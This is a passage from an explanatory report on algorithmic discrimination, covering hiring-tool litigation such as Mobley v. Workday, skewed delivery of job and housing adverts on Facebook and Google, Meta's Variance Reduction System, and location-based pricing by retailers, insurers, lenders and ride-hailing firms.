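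Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a sign of disparate impact. In the worked example, the ratio was 44/56, or 0.79, under the human recruiters, just below that threshold, and 20/80, or 0.25, under the model. The firm would have to show that living in North matters enough for the job to justify this disparity.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 also limits how employers can correct a disparity. They may not adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race or sex.

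### The federal retreat and the states

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had warned employers in May 2023 that they could be liable for the disparate impact of AI tools. It has since removed that guidance from its website, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money.

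An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains part of Title VII and applicants can still sue. But they have lost the help of an agency that can investigate, which matters in cases about software because rejected applicants rarely know how a program scored them.

Several states have moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover automated decision systems and define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. The district could count as a proxy under California's definition in both versions of the worked example, regardless of why it predicts past decisions.

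Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations.

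### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case is a private lawsuit against Workday, which makes software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within an hour or outside business hours, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

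The plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools learn from employers' existing staff and can reproduce their biases, which Workday disputes. They also argue that ordinary résumé details could act as proxies for traits such as race. Mobley attended Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

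In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software takes part in hiring decisions on employers' behalf. A software company may therefore be liable for discrimination, as well as the employers who buy its products.

In May 2025, three weeks after the executive order, Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she explained that whether the system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, so the order is not a finding that Workday discriminated. One of the tools described in the order, Candidate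 Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in a job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "fair" or "low".

Workday then argued that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. According to HR Dive, it cited two federal appeals courts that had ruled this way, but their decisions do not bind courts in California. In March 2026, Judge Lin let the age claims continue but dismissed claims under California law and the federal disability law, as MLex reported in *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). The plaintiffs revised those claims, and in June she allowed the California claims and Hughes's disability claim to go ahead. Companies that run hiring tools from California may now face claims under its law from applicants in other states, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) point out in *California Federal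 Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, in which Workday says that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these applicants. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported similar results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

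That comparison is weak evidence of how the tools affect applicants in general, because it relies on accounts from people who joined the lawsuit after many rejections. If it came from a representative sample, it would favour Workday, because the software cannot have caused rejections at firms that did not use it. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data the company handed over did not include applicants' ages. Prince and Schwarcz describe the same difficulty, since nobody can measure a disparity directly without a record of the trait. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

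### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law has an equivalent of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly allows such a rule only if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", and neither law requires proof of intent.

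The EU's highest court dealt with a geographic proxy in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them. Elsewhere it placed them below 1.7 metres. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the court held that she could claim discrimination. By the same reasoning, the 100 members of group A who live in South might have a claim if the firm's rule disadvantages group B. Britain added a similar protection to the Equality Act in 2024.

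A perfect proxy can count as direct discrimination, which British law rarely allows anyone to justify. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay, while his wife, who was the same age, did not. The House of Lords ruled that this was direct discrimination because the pension age depended on sex, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners. A district that is 80% one group is a much looser proxy, so a British court would probably treat the worked example as indirect discrimination.

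The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants. Makers will have to check their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for hiring tools and most other high-risk uses. Until then, rejected applicants in Europe must rely mainly on existing discrimination and data-protection law.

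## Why are job and housing adverts shown to some groups more than others?

Advertising affects who hears about a job, before hiring software screens any applicants. On sites such as Facebook, the advertiser chooses a target audience, for example every adult in North Carolina. The platform then chooses which members of that audience see the advert, a step known as ad delivery. An employer can therefore aim an advert equally at men and women and still reach mostly men.

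### How the auction picks an audience

Each time a user reaches a space for an advert, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers whose target audience includes that user. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

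The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score rates the advert's text and picture. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta places the bids for them.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click. If we ignore the quality score, the employer's bid is worth 2 cents for each man shown the advert and 1.5 cents for each woman. If the best rival advert is worth 1.8 cents for every user, the employer wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, so a small difference in predicted clicks means that only men see the advert. In practice, rival bids vary from user to user, so the audience is usually skewed towards one group rather than limited to it.

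Prices can have the same effect even when the predictions are equal. Suppose the platform expects 2% of men and 2% of women to click, but shops pay more to reach women, so the best rival advert is worth 1.8 cents for men and 2.2 cents for women. The employer again reaches only men. Bidding $1.20 per click would raise the value of the employer's advert to 2.4 cents for both groups, enough to reach both.

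Meta's system still works in broadly this way. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) describes an auction each time an advert is shown, with machine-learning models that predict clicks or purchases. This causes problems even for advertisers with no interest in fairness, because when they test two versions of an advert, each version can reach different kinds of people, which makes the comparison unreliable.

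### When women cost more to reach

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published the best-known evidence for the price explanation in 2019. They ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it at both sexes. More men than women saw it, even though women who saw it were more likely to click, so a system that only predicted clicks would have favoured women. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that other advertisers were paying more to reach women, especially younger women, so a system that favoured cheaper views showed the advert to more men. This explanation doesn't require the platform to have learned a stereotype about women and science.

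Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether an advert's budget affects who sees it by running the same advert on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it with the smallest budgets, and fewer than 45% with the largest. When the advert was open to all American users, the correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88. A firm with a small budget can therefore show its adverts to a smaller share of women, and may not know it.

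### Arrest adverts and high-paid jobs

The first large studies of discrimination in online advertising examined Google but could not isolate a cause. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, searched for her own name and saw an advert headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. The company's database had no arrest record for her.

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney searched for the full names of 2,184 real people on Google.com and Reuters.com, which carried adverts from Google. She chose first names that parents give mainly to Black or mainly to white babies. On Reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the company Instant Checkmate's adverts for Black-identifying names and 48% of those for white-identifying names. On Google.com, 92% and 80% of its adverts, respectively, suggested an arrest, though the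 80% comes from only 66 adverts. The adverts appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name.

Sweeney suggests how this could happen without anyone planning it. An advertiser could give Google several texts for the same search, and Google would increasingly show whichever got the most clicks. If people clicked on "Arrested?" more often after searching for a Black-sounding name, the system would learn to show it more often for such names. The company that placed the adverts told her it had supplied the same texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first name, which fits this explanation. But she had no click data to test it, and could not rule out that the company had chosen the texts by race. The cost of reaching different viewers is a poor explanation, because both texts came from one advertiser and the names belonged to the people searched for, not the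 people searching.

Price is a more plausible explanation for the other early result. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, created 1,000 simulated web users, set half to male and half to female on Google's settings page, and had them visit job sites. The users then visited the *Times of India* website and recorded the adverts there. Google showed two adverts from a coaching service for "$200k+" jobs 1,852 times to the male users and 318 times to the female ones.

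The coaching service might have asked Google to show its adverts to men, Google might have predicted that men would click more, or other advertisers might have outbid the service for women. Datta and colleagues could not see which, so they did not assign blame. The result also depended on a single advertiser. When they repeated the experiment two months later, its adverts had fallen to 48 showings, all to male profiles, but the overall difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant.

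### Changing only the advert

To separate the effect of prices from that of predictions, Ali and colleagues ran different adverts at the same time, for the same audience and with the same budget, so that all of them faced the same competition. If prices were the only cause of skew, every advert would have reached roughly the same mix of people.

An advert for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, while one for cosmetics reached one that was over 90% female. The picture had the largest effect, since the two adverts reached similar audiences (48% and 40% men) when they had a blank image and no text, and adding a headline or text changed little. When the researchers swapped the pictures partway through a campaign, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

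The speed of this change suggested that Facebook was analysing the pictures itself rather than waiting to see who clicked. To check, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all American users, the invisible pictures with stereotypically male themes were shown to audiences that were about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with stereotypically female themes. The results for the visible versions were much the same. People could not have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so the skew must have come from an automated prediction about who would be interested.

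The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each, and linked them to real vacancies. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so they took names from North Carolina's voter records, which do. They uploaded white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, and inferred each viewer's race from the location. These were some of the results:

| Advert | Audience |
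|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |

Housing adverts also reached different audiences. White people made up an estimated 27% of those who saw an advert for luxury rentals and 49% of those who saw one for cheap houses to buy. The team repeated the housing test with the areas swapped, so that local demand for some kinds of home would not be mistaken for a racial difference. They didn't do this for the job adverts, so regional differences may explain part of the racial gaps in the table. This problem doesn't affect the sex gaps, because Facebook reports viewers' sex directly.

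### Were the viewers better qualified?

Facebook could still argue that it showed each job to the people most likely to be qualified for it. American law lets employers advertise on the basis of genuine qualifications, and more men than women have worked as lumberjacks, for example. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for qualifications by advertising pairs of similar jobs at employers with different proportions of men and women. Delivering for Domino's and for Instacart requires similar skills, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and more than half of Instacart's are women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

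If Facebook considered only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should have reached about the same proportion of women. The researchers ran each pair on three separate audiences. At first they asked the platforms to find people likely to apply, and then they repeated the Facebook tests with a setting that asks only for as many viewers as possible. The table shows how many of the three tests found a statistically significant difference between the sexes:

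| Pair of jobs | Facebook, likely applicants | Facebook, most viewers | LinkedIn, likely applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drivers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales staff | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On Facebook, the employer with relatively more women on its staff had its advert shown to relatively more women. The gaps were smaller when the researchers asked for the most viewers instead of likely applicants, so an employer who asks for likely applicants may be adding to the skew. LinkedIn's one significant result barely passed the threshold, and the researchers report that it went against the stereotype. The evidence for LinkedIn is weaker because LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex. The researchers had to infer it from viewers' counties, which LinkedIn concealed for 31% to 43% of the showings they checked.

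Neither qualifications nor prices easily explain the Facebook results, since both adverts in a pair had the same audience and the same rivals. The remaining explanation is the platform's predictions about who would be interested. Imana and colleagues suspect that the models learned from data that reflected who already works at each company. The predictions might have been accurate, if women really were more likely to click on the Instacart advert. That would explain the skew, but sex would still have no bearing on whether someone is qualified to deliver pizza. A woman who would have clicked on the Domino's advert would be less likely to see it because the models predicted that other women would ignore it.

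### From "ethnic affinity" to a federal settlement

The first legal complaints were about targeting. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, bought a housing advert on Facebook and excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", which Facebook assigned based on their activity on the site. The federal Fair Housing Act forbids housing adverts that discriminate by race. Facebook withdrew some of these exclusion options, and in March 2019 it settled several lawsuits by agreeing to end targeting by age, sex and postcode for housing, job and credit adverts.

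Later that month the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination through both the targeting and the delivery of adverts. Facebook replied that HUD had no evidence that Facebook's delivery system discriminated, and Ali and colleagues published their experiments within days. Their results also mean that restricting targeting can give the platform more influence over who sees an advert, because advertisers who must use broad audiences leave more of the choice to the platform's predictions.

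It was unclear whether American law held a platform responsible for choosing who sees an advert. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what others publish on them. Facebook had argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The delivery experiments contradict this, because the researchers chose the same audience every time and Facebook chose who within it saw each advert.

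HUD passed the case to the Justice Department, which sued and settled in June 2022. Under the terms listed on the Justice Department's web page, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It stopped offering housing advertisers its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which looked for people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build a system to reduce racial and other gaps in the delivery of housing adverts. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether skewed delivery breaks the Act.

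### How the Variance Reduction System works

The new system compares an advert's actual audience with the people it could have reached. For each group, Meta calculates an eligible ratio, which is the group's share of all the adverts that people in the target audience saw over the past 30 days, and a delivery ratio, which is the group's share of the showings of this advert. The variance is half the sum of the differences between these ratios, the same measure that Mucher and colleagues used to compare generated pictures with census figures. If women account for 50% of the eligible showings but only 40% of the advert's actual showings, the variance is 0.1, and Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from men to women to close the gap.

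When the variance is too high, the system changes the bids. In the auction example, raising the bid for women from $1 to $1.30 would make each showing to a woman worth 1.95 cents, enough to beat the rival's 1.8. Lowering the bid for men to 80 cents would also remove the gap, but nobody would see the job, because a showing to a man would be worth 1.6 cents and a showing to a woman 1.5.

Meta knows users' sex from their profiles, but it must estimate their race from their surnames and postcodes. The part of the system that changes the bids doesn't receive anyone's race or sex. It gets the advert's latest variance and an embedding that summarises the user, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid will reduce the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this succeeds, the result is no different from using race and sex directly. But the design does keep protected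 traits out of each individual bid.

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for housing adverts with at least 1,000 showings. The variance must be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of these adverts, and no more than 10% for estimated race in 81% of them. Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets.

### What the monitoring found

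Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta pays and the Justice Department approved, issued five reports on the system between June 2023 and October 2024. It only recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied and compared the results with the targets. It had no access to Meta's internal data, ran no adverts of its own and received no information about costs.

Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of the system in 2025. Meta requires advertisers to label housing adverts, and the label switches the system on, so they couldn't run a housing advert without it. Instead, they ran adverts for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, once with a false housing label and once without. They made 36 comparisons, half for race and half for sex.

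The system reduced the variance for race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. For sex, 15 of the 18 adverts were already below 5% without the system, so there was less to correct. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts that ran with the system on. Those audiences were bound to be fairly close to their own average, so the test shows more clearly that the system changed the audiences than that it hit Meta's target.

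With the system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In four of the six comparisons for the hair-product advert, which usually went mainly to Black women, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. This is much like the auction example, where a lower bid for men means that nobody sees the job.

Job and credit adverts changed much less. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as housing, 43% to 44% of its showings went to Black users. The share was 55% to 60% with a job or credit label and 60% to 65% with no label. This test used only one advert, but it suggests that Meta applied the system more loosely where it had no legal targets to meet.

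The settlement's own measure also leaves room for unfair delivery. It counts showings, not people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also counts every advert equally, whatever its size, and the race target allows Meta to miss the 10% limit for 19% of adverts. In the researchers' sample of about 33,000 political adverts from 2024, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. The researchers did not find that Meta had exempted its biggest advertisers, but Guidehouse's checks would not have revealed such an exemption.

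They also tried splitting an advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. The extra cost therefore comes from Meta's design and is not necessary for fairness. However, splitting a budget by race or sex would mean using those traits openly, which Meta's system avoids.

### France and the position in late 2026

In Europe, people can challenge the way platforms deliver adverts as indirect discrimination. In October 2025 France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, ruled that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was indirect discrimination by sex. The complaint came from the campaign group Global Witness and two French women's organisations. Global Witness had run neutral adverts for jobs such as mechanic and nursery teacher, and Facebook had shown the mechanic advert mainly to men and the nursery teacher advert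 mainly to women. The Défenseur recommended that Meta change the system, but it cannot impose a fine. Meta disagreed with the decision.

In the United States, federal pressure has weakened. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight of Meta's housing adverts would last until June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to prove to an outside reviewer that it meets the targets. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but a 2025 executive order discourages federal cases based on disparate impact, which don't require proof of intent. That makes a new federal case over who is shown the adverts unlikely, because an automated auction makes that choice without any intent to discriminate.

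The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) describes a wider retreat, including the first refusal by the Justice Department and HUD to give the group their complaint data since it began the annual report in 1996. Local fair-housing organisations and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The Alliance, which campaigns on the issue, blames funding cuts for reducing local services, so the fall may reflect fewer places to complain. Complaints are also a poor way to detect skewed delivery, because people rarely know which adverts they did not see.

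Researchers have the same difficulty when they study other companies' adverts instead of buying their own. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) reports gaps between men and women in who sees political adverts, even after allowing for content and targeting. Meta's public archive gives only rough audience figures and no prices or predicted clicks, so the researchers could not tell whether one sex cost more to reach or whether Meta's models predicted less interest from it.

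If a platform stopped using predicted clicks, it would remove only one of the two causes. Low-budget job adverts could still miss women whenever other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach them. Delivering job adverts to a random sample of the target audience would remove both causes, but employers would pay for more views by people with no interest in the job.

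## Do pricing algorithms charge some groups more?

Software can also decide what a customer pays. Investigators have found several cases where prices vary by location and some racial groups face the higher prices more often. There is far less evidence that any seller sets prices based on a customer's race or sex.

### Cost and willingness to pay

A seller can charge some customers more because they cost more to serve, as when an insurer expects more accidents in their district. It can also charge more to customers who seem willing to pay more. Economists call the second practice price discrimination, whether or not prices differ by race or sex.

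Suppose an insurer expects claims of $200 a year from each driver in North and $250 from each driver in South. It adds 20% and charges $240 and $300. A second insurer charges the same prices but expects claims of $200 in both districts. It charges more in South because drivers there rarely compare quotes. Neither insurer knows any driver's race. If 80% of group A live in North and 80% of group B live in South, then under both insurers group A pays an average of $252 and group B pays $288. Because the prices are identical, telling the two insurers apart requires figures for the cost of claims in each district.

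Pricing based on behaviour can produce the same gap as pricing based on location. If a company raises prices for customers who never shop around, and older people shop around less, older people will pay more. The people who accept a high price are not always the richest, since someone with no car and only one shop nearby may have no alternative.

### Staples

In December 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the website of Staples, the American office-supply chain, showed different prices depending on where a visitor seemed to be. The newspaper simulated 20 visits from each of about 42,000 ZIP codes and recorded the price of a stapler, which was either $14.29 or $15.79. It also tested more than 1,000 randomly selected products. About a third varied in price, by 8% on average, according to the passages quoted in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let’s take control of our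 online personas* (2013).

The newspaper compared the prices with local income, race, population and other factors. Distance to a rival's shop was by far the best predictor and appeared to explain more than 90% of the pattern. Seim and Sinkinson (2016), in *Mixed Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, analysed the same data and found a weaker relationship. In their simplest model, distance to the nearest rival accounted for about 40% of the variation in how often a ZIP code got the higher price. That model assumes that every extra mile has the same effect, but the raw data look more like a sudden change at about 20 miles. This mismatch may explain part of the gap between the two estimates.

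RetailWire's *Variable Online Pricing Gaining More Attention* reported Staples' response that its prices reflected factors such as the cost of doing business. Cost is an unconvincing explanation for much of the pattern, because in most ZIP codes the site showed both prices, apparently at random, and the cost of selling a stapler there would not change from one visit to the next. Seim and Sinkinson also hired people to check prices in 85 shops owned by Staples and its two main rivals, and found almost no correlation between Staples' online prices and those in local shops. They suggest that alternating between two prices let Staples earn more from loyal customers without losing all the bargain hunters.

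Staples tended to show higher prices to people in lower-income areas, probably because many of these areas are rural and far from a rival's shop. The mathbabe post suggests that prices may also have followed race, because ZIP codes are segregated, but gives no figures. The data show that Staples varied its prices by location, but not whether any racial group paid more.

### The Princeton Review

In 2015 the Princeton Review, which prepares students for the SAT, a university admissions test, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for its most expensive online tutoring package, depending on the ZIP code a customer typed in. Asians made up 4.9% of the US population but more than 8% of people in the areas with higher prices, according to ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*. Larson, Mattu and Angwin calculated in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic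 Targeting* that Asians were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live in such an area.

Income doesn't explain the whole gap. The ratio was 2.2 in areas with incomes below the national median and 1.4 in areas above it. The results were also similar when the researchers left out New York City, where everyone got the highest price.

The ratio describes how often Asians faced a higher price, not how much more they paid. Sweeney (2019), in *Revisiting Price Discrimination at the Princeton Review*, confuses the two when she describes Asians as likely to pay almost twice as much, since the top price was only 27% above the lowest. She proposed repeating the study, but by then the website worked differently.

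The company answered that its prices reflected local costs and competition, that tutors usually lived in the same areas as their students, and that any difference between groups was incidental. Its pricing regions were large, which makes deliberate targeting less likely. Some covered several states, and an Asian family in Queens got the same price as a white family in Manhattan. The gap therefore came mostly from where in the country Asian Americans live. The company did not publish its tutors' costs, so outsiders could not check whether they justified the prices. The study also counted residents, so it doesn't show what the company's customers paid.

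### Car insurance and minority neighbourhoods

Insurance is easier to test, because most US states require differences in premiums to reflect differences in expected losses. In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared premiums with claims in the four states that supplied data on payouts by ZIP code. To rule out differences between drivers, they used quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. They then compared mostly minority areas with other areas where insurers paid out similar amounts per car. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* gives these results for areas with high payouts:

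| State | Insurers charging over 10% more in minority areas |
|---|---|
| Illinois | 33 of 34 |
| Missouri | 21 of 25 |
| Texas | 9 of 18 |
| California | 8 of 21 |

ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* reports that Chicago insurers paid out $172 a year per car in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority area, and $216 in Lake View, a largely white one. Yet Geico quoted the same imaginary teacher $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

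The Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, replied that insurers don't collect data on race or discriminate by it. That doesn't explain the gap, since a ZIP code can carry much of the same information. California's insurance regulator made a better objection, that ProPublica had used the average payout across all insurers, and one company's losses in a ZIP code may be quite different. ProPublica could check this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a public filing. With those figures, the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary rose from 14% to 21%.

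Illinois's regulator called the method incomplete and oversimplified. Average payouts predicted some companies' premiums poorly, which ProPublica took as a sign that premiums had little to do with risk. But average payouts may also be a noisy measure of risk. If accidents cost more in minority areas, a noisy measure would capture only part of the difference, and the rest would look like unfair pricing.

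The Illinois gap also seems to come mostly from price differences between Chicago and the rest of the state. Allstate Indemnity charged 42% more in risky minority areas across Illinois but less than 2% more within Chicago, where only eight insurers had a gap above 10%. Gaps are smaller within Chicago partly because state law requires each insurer to charge the same price for injury cover throughout the city.

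Some insurers have also considered how customers respond to prices. Allstate disclosed in filings that it used "price optimization" in at least 24 states, although it told ProPublica that it priced by the likelihood of loss, as the law requires. Regulators feared that the technique would raise premiums for people who don't shop around, and Maryland banned it in 2014. ProPublica knew of no study of the technique's effect on minority neighbourhoods.

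### Mortgage rates from people and algorithms

Mortgages allow a closer comparison of customers who cost the lender the same. American lenders sell many of their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that take on the risk of default. In return, they charge the lender a fee from a table based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers fall in the same cell of the table, the lender has no reason based on credit risk to charge them different rates.

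Robert Bartlett and colleagues used this rule in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). They found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than other borrowers of equal risk, especially in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The difference cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year, counting loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Online lenders that relied on algorithms had about the same gap as other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and a smaller one on FHA loans.

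These figures replace those in a 2019 draft, which put the cost at $765 million a year and found a gap 40% smaller at algorithmic lenders than at lenders who met applicants in person. The draft suggested that both kinds of lender might charge more where they faced little competition or where borrowers shopped around less. An algorithm can set prices this way without meeting borrowers or recording their race.

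In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found that differences in discount points offset the racial gaps in interest rates on FHA loans. Discount points are fees that borrowers can often pay at the start to get a lower rate. Lenders offered both groups the same combinations of fees and rates, but minority borrowers more often chose a low fee and a high rate, perhaps because they had less cash. Comparing interest rates alone can therefore overstate the racial gap in what loans cost.

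### Removing race from a credit model

When a lender keeps the risk of default, a prediction about the borrower turns directly into a price. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans and loses everything if a borrower defaults. If p is the chance of default, c is what the lender pays for its own money and r is the interest rate, the lender breaks even when

(1 + r) × (1 − p) = 1 + c

If c is 4%, the lender must charge 6.1% to a borrower with a 2% chance of default and 8.3% to one with a 4% chance. Any difference between groups in predicted default therefore leads to a difference in their interest rates.

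Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess tested whether hiding race from the model would close such a gap. For *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), they took data on real mortgage applicants in the Boston area, simulated which of them would default, and trained machine-learning models to predict the defaults. The models predicted higher risks for minority applicants. Removing race barely changed the gap, and it persisted when they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, because the remaining variables still contained similar information.

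Gillis and Spiess then retrained one type of model on different random samples of the applicants. The resulting models used different variables but made similar predictions overall. A regulator judging the models by their inputs might approve one and reject another, even though both would lead to similar prices. The researchers recommend running a lender's pricing rule on a chosen set of applicants and comparing the prices. Their experiment shows that removing race from the inputs can fail to eliminate price gaps between groups, but because they simulated the defaults, it doesn't measure the gap at any real lender.

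### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Few companies publish enough data for outsiders to study their prices, but Chicago requires ride-hailing firms such as Uber and Lyft to report their trips. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy’s Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) analyzed about 68 million of 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019, leaving out shared rides and incomplete records. They calculated the average fare per mile for trips that began or ended in each census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, and compared it with the makeup of the tract's population.

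For each characteristic, they split the tracts at many points, such as 20% and 60% non-white, calculated an effect size at each split, and took a weighted average of the results. Fares per mile were higher for trips that ended in tracts with more non-white residents (effect size 0.32) or more people in poverty (0.28). Fares were also higher in tracts with younger residents (0.69). Taxi fares over the same period showed no significant link to race or poverty.

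The comparison with taxis suggests that how ride-hailing firms set fares matters, but not that they considered anyone's race. Trips to tracts with more non-white residents also took longer per mile, with an effect size of 0.31. Ride-hailing firms charge for time as well as distance, so slow traffic could account for much of the higher fare per mile. Fares also rise when drivers are scarce. If drivers avoid poor or minority areas because of prejudice or fear of crime, the pricing formula will raise fares there. Pandey and Caliskan could not test this, because the data include completed trips but not ride requests or the number of available drivers.

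The data also didn't describe the passengers. A white office worker visiting a restaurant in a mostly Black neighbourhood counts towards that neighbourhood's fares, so the study shows a difference between places and can't show that Black passengers paid more than white passengers for the same journey. The figures are old, too. Tom Slee's *Chicago Ridehail Charts* explains that Uber's "upfront pricing" can set an individual price for each trip based on many factors, so the relationship may be different today.

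### Different prices for the same groceries

Newer concerns are about prices set for individuals rather than neighbourhoods. Sellers can use a person's location, browsing history or past purchases to choose a price, a practice critics call surveillance pricing (Broderick, 2026, *FTC warns retailers about AI-powered personalized pricing*).

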